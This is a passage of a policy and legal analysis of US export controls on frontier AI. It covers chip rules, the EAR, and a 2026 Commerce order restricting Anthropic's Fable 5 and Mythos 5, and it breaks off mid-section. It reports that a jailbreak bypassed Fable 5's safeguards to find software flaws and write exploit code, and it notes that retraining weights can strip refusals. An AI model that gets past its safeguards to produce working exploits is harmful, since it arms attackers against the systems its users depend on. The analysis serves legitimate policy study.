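# Restricting the foreign training and export of frontier AI models by weapons capability

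## How frontier models are trained, served and brought under export control

Export control law determines which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, who may receive them and for what use. The United States has long applied it to arms and to dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications. AI came under these controls through hardware. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the dual-use system, restricted exports of advanced computing chips. It revised those limits a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and in January 2025 it added a control on the files that contain trained models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered a single developer, Anthropic, to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable and Mythos models, according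 to an alert by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq.

These measures concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model that can find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them is useful to a hostile intelligence service, and officials also fear that models could help develop chemical and biological weapons. But American companies sell access to these models worldwide, and many in Washington consider customers' reliance on them a strategic asset.

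There are three questions to settle. The first is whether foreign dependence on American chips, data centres and hosted models is a lasting advantage or one that customers and rivals will wear away. The second is under what conditions the United States should bar a model with serious weapons capabilities from being trained abroad or exported. The third is what stated finding or measurement should trigger the bar.

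### From chips to a hosted model

A frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, many of them Nvidia's, wired together in a data centre. A developer can buy these chips or rent remote access to them, which means using their computing power over a network. A developer that rents receives none of the underlying hardware, software or technology, as the law firm WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In the mid-2020s, companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they appeared free to rent time on the same chips in neighbouring countries, according to a commentary in the National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

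American rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by bit length makes speeds at different precisions comparable. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion sixteen-bit operations a second scores 16,000. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip first sold in 2022, has a similar score. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s, or about 16,000 each. For a group of chips, BIS has licence applicants add up the scores to get the aggregate TPP, under a provision that CustomsMobile reproduces.

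TPP is a rate, while training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. American rules repeatedly use the figure of 10^26 operations. At their theoretical peak, 750 H100s perform about 7.5 × 10^17 sixteen-bit operations a second, so they would need more than four years to reach 10^26. Finishing in 100 days would take about 11,600 H100s, and more in practice, because no training run keeps every chip at its peak.

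During that time, the chips adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights. A BIS policy statement of May 2025, summarised by Kirkland & Ellis (2025), defines training as feeding large quantities of data into the model and using optimisation algorithms to evaluate and improve its outputs. In a language model, the algorithm compares the model's prediction of the next fragment of text with the actual one, then shifts billions of weights slightly to improve the next prediction. Developers usually go on to fine-tune the model, a shorter round of training in which it learns to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests.

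All this spending produces a file containing the model's weights. For a model with a trillion weights at sixteen bits each, the file takes up two terabytes and fits on one ordinary disk drive. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, copy it, and train it further, including to remove its refusals. Some developers publish the file for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models.

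Other developers keep the weights on servers they own or rent and sell hosted access. Customers type into a website or connect their own software through an application programming interface (API), which carries requests and answers. Chips in the server run each request through the weights and return text. The customer never holds the weights, and the provider can filter requests, keep records and close the account. A provider with customers on several continents may well put copies of the weights in data centres near them, so the weights can be in a foreign country even when no foreigner has a copy.

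### Where a state can intervene

A government that wants to keep a model, or the ability to make one, from certain people has five points at which to act.

| Point of intervention | What happens there | What a state can do |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of chips | A manufacturer ships processors and servers | Refuse, ration or attach conditions to the hardware |
| Remote access to chips | A data centre rents out computing power | Forbid certain customers, or cap what they may rent |
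| Place of training | A developer runs the training in some country | Confine training to home territory or approved sites |
| Transfer of weights | Someone sends the file to another person or country | License each transfer, including one to the developer's own servers abroad |
| Hosted access | A customer uses the model over a network | Limit who may log in, or which capabilities they get |

The choice between restricting chips, model weights and hosted access is partly a choice about when to act. A rule on chips takes effect before anyone knows what the resulting model can do, and it applies equally to a firm that wants to forecast the weather. Once the weights exist, officials can test the model and fit the restriction to what they find, but leaked weights cannot be recalled. Hosted access is the easiest to withdraw, but restrictions on it are also the most visible to paying customers,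 who may switch to another provider in response.

### The American licensing system

Several statutes govern American exports. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021) lists separate regimes for defence articles, nuclear materials and dual-use goods. AI has so far fallen under the dual-use regime, which rests on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act, codified in the United States Code as *Export Control Reform* (2019), directs the President to control exports of "items", meaning commodities, software and technology. It defines technology broadly, as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item. It also directs the President to control what Americans do anywhere in the world in connection with nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, and foreign military intelligence services, even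 if no item crosses a border.

The Act also declares it US policy to use export controls only after full consideration of their effect on the US economy, and only to the extent necessary. It requires a process for assessing foreign availability, which means whether a comparable foreign item exists in sufficient quantity to make a US control ineffective.

Exporters deal mostly with the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules that BIS writes under the Act. An exporter first checks whether its item is "subject to the EAR". According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, this covers nearly everything in the United States, items of American origin wherever they are, and foreign goods with more than a set share of controlled American content (usually 10 or 25 per cent by value, depending on the destination, though any amount is enough for some items). Published information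 and software are not subject to the EAR, so the regulations largely do not apply to open-weight models. BIS has jurisdiction over items that are subject to the EAR and may require a licence for them, but not all of them need one.

BIS classifies items using its Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, where 3 stands for electronics and A for equipment. In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* created 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced unpublished models, where 4 stands for computers and E for technology. BIS never enforced that rule and deleted the entry in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are designated EAR99, and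 most of them can be exported without a license.

The classification and the destination together determine whether the exporter needs a licence. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the most relevant here is Country Group D:5, the arms-embargoed countries, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. If a licence is required, the exporter applies to BIS, which may grant it, refuse it or grant it with conditions. The conditions can be detailed. Under a rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on January 15, which covers certain chips bound for China, total shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers, and the recipient must screen out unauthorised remote users. BIS also announces in advance whether it is inclined to approve or refuse applications. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless the applicant gives it a strong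 reason not to. The 2025 rule applied that presumption to exports of advanced weights to most of the world, according to a law-firm summary on Mondaq.

End-use controls, by contrast, depend on what the recipient will do with the item. They can require a licence for a destination that would otherwise need none if the exporter has "knowledge" of a forbidden use. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that the use is highly probable. The chip rule of November 2026 is an end-use control on chips for any data centre in the world that gives companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau more than a set amount of computing power. Such controls can also apply long after the sale. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that an operator that later uses installed chips for the restricted purpose needs authorisation from BIS at that point.

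"Export" covers more than physical shipment. It includes sending a file out of the country and reexporting an item from one foreign country to another. BIS can also regulate a change of user or use within a single foreign country. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, BIS treats the release as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US permanent residents and certain protected persons, such as refugees, do not count as foreign nationals under this rule. AI developers employ researchers from many countries, so a licence requirement on technology can apply to sharing it with their own staff.

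These controls all work through published rules, which take time to write. The Commerce Department can act faster by sending an is-informed letter. Congress authorised it to tell a person "individually by specific notice" that a named export now needs a licence, and the letter binds that recipient without changing the regulations for everyone else. For goods made abroad, BIS may give the notice orally if it follows up in writing within two working days. The Anthropic order took the form of an is-informed letter.

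The last tool, the foreign direct product rule, extends American jurisdiction to items that may never have been in the United States. A foreign-made item becomes subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Each version of the rule adds a second test based on where the item is going or who will use it. For advanced AI chips, any destination in the world meets the second test, and BIS kept that scope in its November 2026 revision. The leading chip factories in Taiwan depend on American software and machinery, so their AI chips come under American law wherever they are sold. The 2025 rule tried the same approach on model weights, claiming jurisdiction over models that anyone trained abroad in facilities equipped with controlled American chips. That claim no longer applies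 to any models because 4E091 is gone.

### A German customer and an Irish server

Suppose an engineering firm in Munich pays an American developer to use its model. The developer trained the model in Texas and serves European customers from a data centre in Ireland, on chips made in Taiwan.

The foreign direct product rule makes the chips subject to the EAR, so BIS could require a licence for Ireland. It does not currently require one based on destination, because Ireland is neither in the restricted country groups nor among the five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, that BIS added in November 2026. The end-use control would not apply to the Munich firm either. But if a Chinese group bought the firm, and the firm then rented enough chips in Ireland to train its own model, the data centre would need a licence to serve the firm.

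Training in Texas involves no export, apart from what the developer releases to foreign members of its staff. If the developer had trained the model in Ireland, no general rule would have prohibited it, and officials would have had to restrict the training through controls on the chips, or on the code and know-how that the developer sent there. They would also have had a weaker basis for controlling the weights, because it is less clear that weights produced in Ireland are of American origin.

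When the developer copies the finished file from Texas to its Irish servers, it sends an item out of the United States. Export controls can apply even though the same company is at both ends, because Congress told the President to apply them regardless of the nature of the transaction, including an "inter-company arrangement". The regulations exempt technology and software that a company sends or stores with end-to-end encryption, outside the D:5 countries, but it is doubtful that this exemption helps here because the servers have to decrypt the weights to run them. No entry on the control list now names weights, so the transfer probably needs no licence, but an is-informed letter could impose a licence requirement overnight.

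The engineer in Munich only types a question and reads the answer. She receives no chips, code or weights. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions are still on its website, according to Mayer Brown's alert on Mondaq. On that view, BIS would have nothing to license. The June 2026 order to Anthropic rests on the opposite view.

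## Whether access to a hosted model is an export: the June 2026 order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They run on the same underlying model but differ in their safeguards, the refusal training, filters and monitoring that keep users from a model's dangerous capabilities. Anthropic sold Fable 5, which had the stronger safeguards, to the public. It gave Mythos 5 to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) rates Mythos 5 above every other model and all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws.

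### Eighteen days in June

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) carries a Reuters report based on a copy of the letter, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. The company would now need a licence to export or reexport the models, transfer them within a foreign country or release them to a foreign person inside the United States, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The requirement had no exception for Anthropic's own foreign staff and would last until BIS revised or rescinded it. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties"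 for any breach.

These terms did not restrict American users. But the requirement took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government was recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

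Over that weekend, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials the following Monday, and the two sides then talked daily.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which dropped the licence requirement for some Mythos 5 users. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes his finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the exemption covered organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic described the organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed under the full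 restriction, even though it was the version with more safeguards. That makes sense if officials cared mainly about who the users were, because Anthropic could vet a short list of companies but not the public.

The third letter, dated 30 June, withdrew the controls altogether. A licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. It moved more slowly with Mythos 5 and said it was still coordinating with the government on access for further American and foreign partners, though it no longer needed a licence to serve them.

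Anthropic committed to letting designated government partners test important new models and their safeguards before release, notifying them quickly of serious failures in those safeguards, setting aside staff and computing power for joint research, and working with other developers towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard. The company presented some of this as a continuation of nearly two years of cooperation, so it is hard to say how much of it resulted from the order. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes a post in which Lutnick gave a different reason for the withdrawal, that BIS had evaluated the diversion risks that the two models "now presented".

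### What set off the order

Some of the background is undisputed. Someone found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards, and the government learned of it. The jailbroken model identified software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says that the jailbreak was found by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), sets out two conflicting accounts of how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor flaws that were already known.

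Anthropic's post of 30 June added that in one case the model had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, which the company's first statement had left out. Anthropic then gave the same task to at least eight other models, including its own less capable Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that all of them could produce the same demonstration. It also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and said that this blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases.

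Those are a company's own tests in a dispute about its own product. Commerce has offered assurances but no results. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department, is responsible for such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought well of safeguards that the government had treated as inadequate, though strong safeguards can still have a serious gap.

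Other parts of the story rest on unnamed sources or suspicion. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this, and said only that the order "wasn't based on a phone call". A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Just Security, 2026) notes speculation that the order singled Anthropic out for this reason. The timing is consistent with that explanation but does not prove it.

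### The argument for the order

Commerce did not respond when Reuters asked about its legal authority, so its argument has to come from the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. For the order to stop Anthropic from serving an ordinary customer in Munich, four claims must all hold:

1. Congress and the regulations allow Commerce to impose a licence requirement of this kind by letter.
2. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are technology that the law can control.
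3. Anthropic releases that technology, and so exports it, when it lets a foreign person use the model.
4. The risk of diversion to hostile military intelligence is wide enough to justify a licence for every foreign person in the world.

Lutnick cited two provisions as authority to act by letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports of an item if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

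The trouble with section 4817 is procedural. Six days after the order, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5* (2026) whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that, in their reading, the Act requires before officials can identify an emerging technology. Kessler testified in July that the order had undergone no interagency review and needed none, because is-informed letters do not follow the procedure for licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review. That explains why BIS could send a letter quickly, but not how the two models came to count as an emerging technology within three days of their release.

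Section 744.22 has a different weakness. It applies to exports of items already subject to the EAR, so Commerce cannot use it to show that a model is such an item or that a login is an export. It also concerns users from a defined set of countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported offensive capabilities give the risk finding some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

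The best defence of the order's worldwide scope is that a ban limited to China would achieve little if Anthropic cannot tell where its users come from, because a Chinese intelligence officer could open an account through a company in Munich. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, makes a similar case for the government, arguing that a fast, sweeping suspension is the cautious course and that officials can sort out the technical merits later. This is a reasonable argument for a short emergency measure, but as a general rule it would justify a global ban on almost any online service that an intelligence agency might find useful.

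### Whether a model is technology

Under the Act, information counts as technology only if it is necessary for developing, producing or using some item. The regulations say "required" instead of "necessary". Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick's letter does not identify any such item. One could argue that the model is technology for developing software that breaks into computers, but that argument would depend heavily on what the model returns and to whom.

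There was little precedent. The 2025 rule on unpublished weights did not address whether a whole model counts as "technology". The regulatory definition of that term mentions "models", but the wording dates from 1996 or earlier, long before models of this kind existed.

Anthropic might also have argued that the regulations did not cover Fable 5 because they exclude published software. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this argument plausible. It looks weak if a model is published only when its weights are released, as is ordinarily assumed, since no one outside the company's control had received them. The argument is stronger if the government is right that a model is released each time it answers a user's question, because Anthropic would then have released Fable 5 to the general public three days before the letter.

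### Whether an answer releases the model

Treating access to a hosted model as an export is the weakest step in the argument, because the weights, architecture and source code stay on the server. Tech Policy Press describes what crosses the border as access to a capability rather than possession of a technology.

For people inside the United States, whether access to a hosted model is an export depends on the meaning of "release" in the deemed export rule. When BIS revised the rules in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A user who reads a model's answers learns very little about how the model works. If a model's answers do not release its technology, Commerce had no power to stop a foreign student in Boston from using Fable 5.

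The government would probably reply that access to a model amounts to release if enough of its answers can be used to reproduce much of what it does. In distillation, someone sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, extracted capabilities from its models in this way.

The Harvard Law Review answers this with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers execute object code, which people mostly cannot. With effort, an engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from the object code, yet the regulations leave object code out of the deemed export rule. If the possibility of laborious reconstruction does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should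 make access through a chat window one. The analogy is imperfect because distillation at scale may be easier than reverse engineering a large program. But that is a reason for rules against bulk extraction, which most of Anthropic's customers were not doing.

### The cloud opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014

The industry has long relied on BIS's three advisory opinions about remote computing. In the first (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009), the bureau told a company that renting out computing capacity over the internet is not subject to the EAR, because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. The provider therefore has no duty to ask about a customer's nationality. If a customer exports data that result from the computation, the provider is not the exporter.

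The 2009 opinion has limits. A provider that sends the customer controlled software, or unpublished manuals and instructions for using the service, is still exporting. A service that is not an export can also be unlawful, because American persons need a licence for any service that they know will directly assist chemical or biological weapons work anywhere, or missile work in certain countries. BIS also warned that different facts could lead to different obligations.

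According to National Law Review, BIS reasoned in a 2011 opinion that a cloud provider's foreign staff may monitor user-generated controlled technology without causing a deemed export by the provider, because the provider is not the exporter. This would not have helped Anthropic's foreign researchers much, because they work on the company's own model and the opinion concerned material belonging to customers.

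The third opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), comes closest to the case of a hosted model. It concerns customers who use an application, with all its features, on the provider's server and never download it. The software included encryption products on the control list, and some users were foreign governments. BIS still found no export of software. The foreign user sends data to the server and gets processed data back. But BIS added that "there may be export of technology in this context".

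Specialists had reservations about the early opinions. Nixon Peabody (2011), a law firm, observed that they covered few scenarios and put the burden of compliance on users. According to Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011), the opinions' reasoning fit poorly with normal export concepts.

A language model also differs from the services that BIS considered. The company that requested the 2009 opinion had told BIS that cloud providers could not see what their customers were running, but Anthropic screens requests automatically and keeps Fable 5 customer data for 30 days. In the 2014 case, the customer got back its own data in processed form, whereas a language model can return information that the customer never had. The main conclusion, that using software on someone else's server does not export the software, still holds despite these differences. But the differences, like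 the reservation in the 2014 opinion, weaken any claim that nothing a provider sends back could be an export.

### Weights, a harmless answer and an exploit

Sending someone a model's weights is by far the clearest case of exporting the model, because the recipient then holds all of it. Rozenshtein calls weights "the cleanest fit" for export control, since they are the technology itself. There is a small doubt about whether sharing weights with foreign staff inside the United States counts as an export. Weights are long lists of numbers that computers execute and people cannot read, so they arguably resemble object code, which the deemed export rule does not cover. The 2025 control list entry would have settled the question by classing weights as technology, but BIS has since deleted it. The classification hardly matters for transfers abroad, because sending either software or technology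 out of the country is an export.

A control on weights would have restricted Anthropic's foreign researchers but not its customers, who never receive the weights. The company may have needed some of those researchers to repair the safeguards. Lutnick's second letter exempted the foreign researchers.

Suppose, at the other extreme, that the engineer in Munich asks for a translation of a parts list. The model stays where it is, and the text she gets back has no bearing on any weapon. The 2014 opinion covers this case almost exactly. The definition of technology is broad, so it might include some harmless answers, such as instructions for servicing an industrial pump. Even then, the provider has exported the instructions, not the model, and such information seldom needs a licence.

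Returning working exploit code is harder to classify. If a user gets past the safeguards and the model writes a program that breaks into a widely used server, the user has new code that works without the model. That code is software, and any explanation that comes with it may be technology. Rozenshtein suggests that such outputs could count as information necessary to develop or use items that the regulations already cover, such as tools for conducting cyberattacks. This theory avoids the dispute about release, because the output plainly reaches the user. It may even apply inside the United States, since the deemed export rule covers source code and most exploit code arrives in readable form.

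So an individual exploit sent abroad is quite plausibly an export. Whether it needs a licence depends on how BIS classifies it, where it goes and who receives it. Code for a flaw that is already public may fall outside the regulations.

None of this justifies the June order as written. Lutnick's letter named the two models and did not mention outputs. When a customer logs in, the dangerous output does not exist yet, and BIS's own position is that potential access is not a release. Even if some answers would be exports, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest to justify barring foreigners from using the models at all. The two sides disagreed on that factual question. If Haiku 4.5 can write the same exploit, the Amazon finding gives little reason to ban Fable 5 in particular.

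### Other legal routes and the Legion lawsuit

Commerce might have had a stronger legal case if it had relied on the Act's controls on American support for foreign military intelligence services instead of calling access an export. Those controls do not depend on an export, and the 2009 opinion applied the same idea to cloud services that knowingly assist chemical or biological weapons work. An order on this basis could have barred Anthropic from serving such users and required it to take reasonable steps to find them. It would have been much harder to extend to every foreign person, including the company's own foreign engineers.

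BIS could also publish a control that applies to all developers. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a temporary holding category on the control list, once officials have identified the technical characteristics that concern them. That would answer the complaint that the order singles out one company, but the control would still apply only to exports. Sanctions law already covers some cloud services, and the Treasury has used it against Russia. However, the statute behind those sanctions protects "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. Congress could settle whether BIS can control remote access by giving it express authority, as a bill the House passed in January 2026 would do. That bill suggests that many legislators think BIS lacks the authority now.

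A lawsuit might have settled some of these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued in the federal court in Washington (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225). Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order exceeded the 2018 Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction. A week later Commerce lifted the controls, and Legion dropped the case. One of its lawyers said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that the suit had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and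 without process".

The dismissal left that question open. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement because the risks had changed, without conceding that he had lacked the power to impose it. At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that developers have now seen that the bureau can restrict a model's spread if they stay out of the voluntary process set up in June.

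## Whether dependence on American cloud services is a lasting advantage

Foreign governments and customers had also seen what the bureau could do. At a lunch during the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next, it would damage American AI companies as well as the economies that build on their products. President Trump and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI were at the lunch, according to National Law Review. Macron's warning challenged the common view in Washington that foreign customers' reliance adds to American power.

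### Four layers of dependence

The power that comes from a customer's reliance depends on what the customer relies on. A country whose data centres run on American-designed chips may need the US government's consent to buy more, but the chips it has already installed keep working. Data-centre operators such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google rent out storage and computing power. If an operator closes an account, the customer loses everything it runs there, which may include its payroll and email. A provider can cut off a hosted model within hours, as Anthropic did in June, but the customer loses only the model. Customers who hold the weights of an open-weight model on their own machines are the least exposed, because no one can withdraw their copy and they need the publisher only for new versions.

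A supplier's market share is its portion of sales at one of these layers. Leverage is the ability to get something from a customer or its government by threatening to withhold supply. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes it as a bargaining advantage that comes from an actor's position in a network. The size of that advantage depends on how much the customer would lose before it found a replacement, and on how much the cutoff would harm the country that ordered it. A supplier with 10 per cent of a market can therefore have more leverage than one with 90 per cent, if the smaller supplier makes a part that nobody else makes and the larger one's customers can switch quickly.

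### American firms' share of cloud services and computing power

Most current figures for cloud services come from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm. The table combines its estimates for the first three quarters of 2026, as reported in Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that's accelerating* (2026), CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* and TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026).

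| | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| World spending | $129bn | $143bn | $167.7bn |
| AWS | 28% | 28% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 21% | 20% | 19% |
| Google | 14% | 15% | 16% |
| The three together | 63% | 63% | 61% |

CRN gives the three companies a combined share of 67 per cent for the second quarter, which does not match its figures for each company. Their share of public cloud services alone was 67 per cent in the first quarter, so CRN may have mixed up the two measures.

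Among smaller American companies, ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) puts Oracle at 4 per cent of the world market in the third quarter, SpaceX/xAI at 3, and CoreWeave and Anthropic at 2 each. These four and the three larger American firms together had about 72 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for China's Alibaba.

The American position in AI chips is stronger still. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* cites an estimate from Stanford's AI Index that American firms accounted for 96 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, with Nvidia at 67 per cent, Google at 18 and Amazon at 11. This estimate counts chips by the company that designed them. An Nvidia processor in a French or Saudi data centre counts as American, whoever owns and runs it, so the figure measures only dependence on American chips.

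World totals for cloud spending are also a poor measure of foreign dependence because they include what Americans buy from each other. The United States is by far the largest cloud market, and its share of world spending rose in the first half of 2026, according to ITPro's *Cloud infrastructure spending just hit an eight-year high* (2026).

The German trade magazine Speicherguide complains in *US-Infrastruktur boomt* (2026) that American suppliers mostly publish no reliable European figures for storage and usage-based services. Company sales give some idea of the gap between American and European providers. OVHcloud, a French company and one of Europe's few sizeable providers, had sales of €275.3 million in the three months to November 2025 and expected to grow by 5 to 7 per cent over its financial year, according to TelecomTV's *Signs of life in Europe's sovereign cloud sector* (2026). AWS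 took in about $46 billion worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, more than a hundred times as much, and was growing at 39 per cent a year.

### The theory of leverage

In *Weaponised interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) give the standard account of how such a position becomes power. They first observe that economic networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because new members prefer to connect where others already have and many services become more useful as more people join. Leaving an established hub is hard, because a challenger has to offer something better and also persuade many users to move together.

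Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and a bank that left would have had trouble reaching the others.

A state with authority over a hub can exploit it in two ways. It can watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or it can deny others the use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, the state also needs laws and agencies that can compel the hub's operator to act.

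The argument for a lasting American advantage, applied to AI, has four premises. First, foreign customers have no good substitute for American chips, clouds and models. Second, switching would be slow and expensive. Third, the United States can cut off or watch the users it chooses while still serving the rest. Fourth, using this power does not drive the other customers away. If all four are true, Washington should want as many foreign customers as possible and need not worry much about how often it threatens them.

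### Substitutes and the cost of switching

American chips do lack substitutes. Huawei's share of world capacity is growing but small, and according to National Law Review, every credible national AI programme outside the two leading countries still depends on Nvidia hardware.

According to Phenomenal World (2025), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, persuaded Trump to lift a ban on selling one of the company's chips to China by arguing that America is better off if China depends on American designs than if it goes without them. This assumes that China will agree to depend on them. After Washington allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing discouraged its own laboratories from buying it, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*. The H200 was better than the Chinese chips those laboratories could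 get, but Beijing wanted demand to go to domestic manufacturers. A government willing to accept worse hardware for that purpose can reduce its dependence even when no equal substitute exists.

Switching costs matter more with data-centre operators. DeepL, a translation company in Cologne, trained its models in a Swedish data centre and processed customers' data on its own servers in Germany and Iceland, which it advertised to privacy-conscious Europeans. In April 2026 it told paying customers that it would start using AWS as well. Kaltheuner and Saari (2026) give three reasons in *How AI Keeps Europe Hooked on US Cloud*. DeepL's multinational customers want the same fast service everywhere, and the company could not provide live voice translation worldwide from southern Sweden. Building its own data centres would have required debt before a planned stock market listing. AWS also runs a marketplace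 through which large companies already buy software. A European rival to AWS would have to match its global network and sales channel, and cheaper servers would not be enough.

Hosted models are much easier to replace than the messaging system that banks share. A bank needs to be on the same system as other banks, but an engineer in Munich gains almost nothing from other people using the same model, so she can switch on her own. Many developers already send their requests through routing platforms, where changing models can mean changing one setting. Companies that switch still have to retest their software and repeat their security checks.

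Whether a customer can switch away from American services depends partly on how strong a model it needs. Nearly all the strongest models come from the United States or China. National Law Review cites Stanford's count of 59 notable American releases in 2025, 35 Chinese ones and no more than eight from any other country. A customer that needs the very best model and will not use a Chinese one therefore has few alternatives, but it would have many more if it could accept a model some months behind the frontier.

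Washington can cut off a hosted model faster than anything else it controls, but customers can also replace hosted models most easily. Chips are the hardest to replace, but withholding them takes the longest to hurt. This complicates the argument that dependence on American cloud services is a lasting advantage.

### Cutting off some users and watching others

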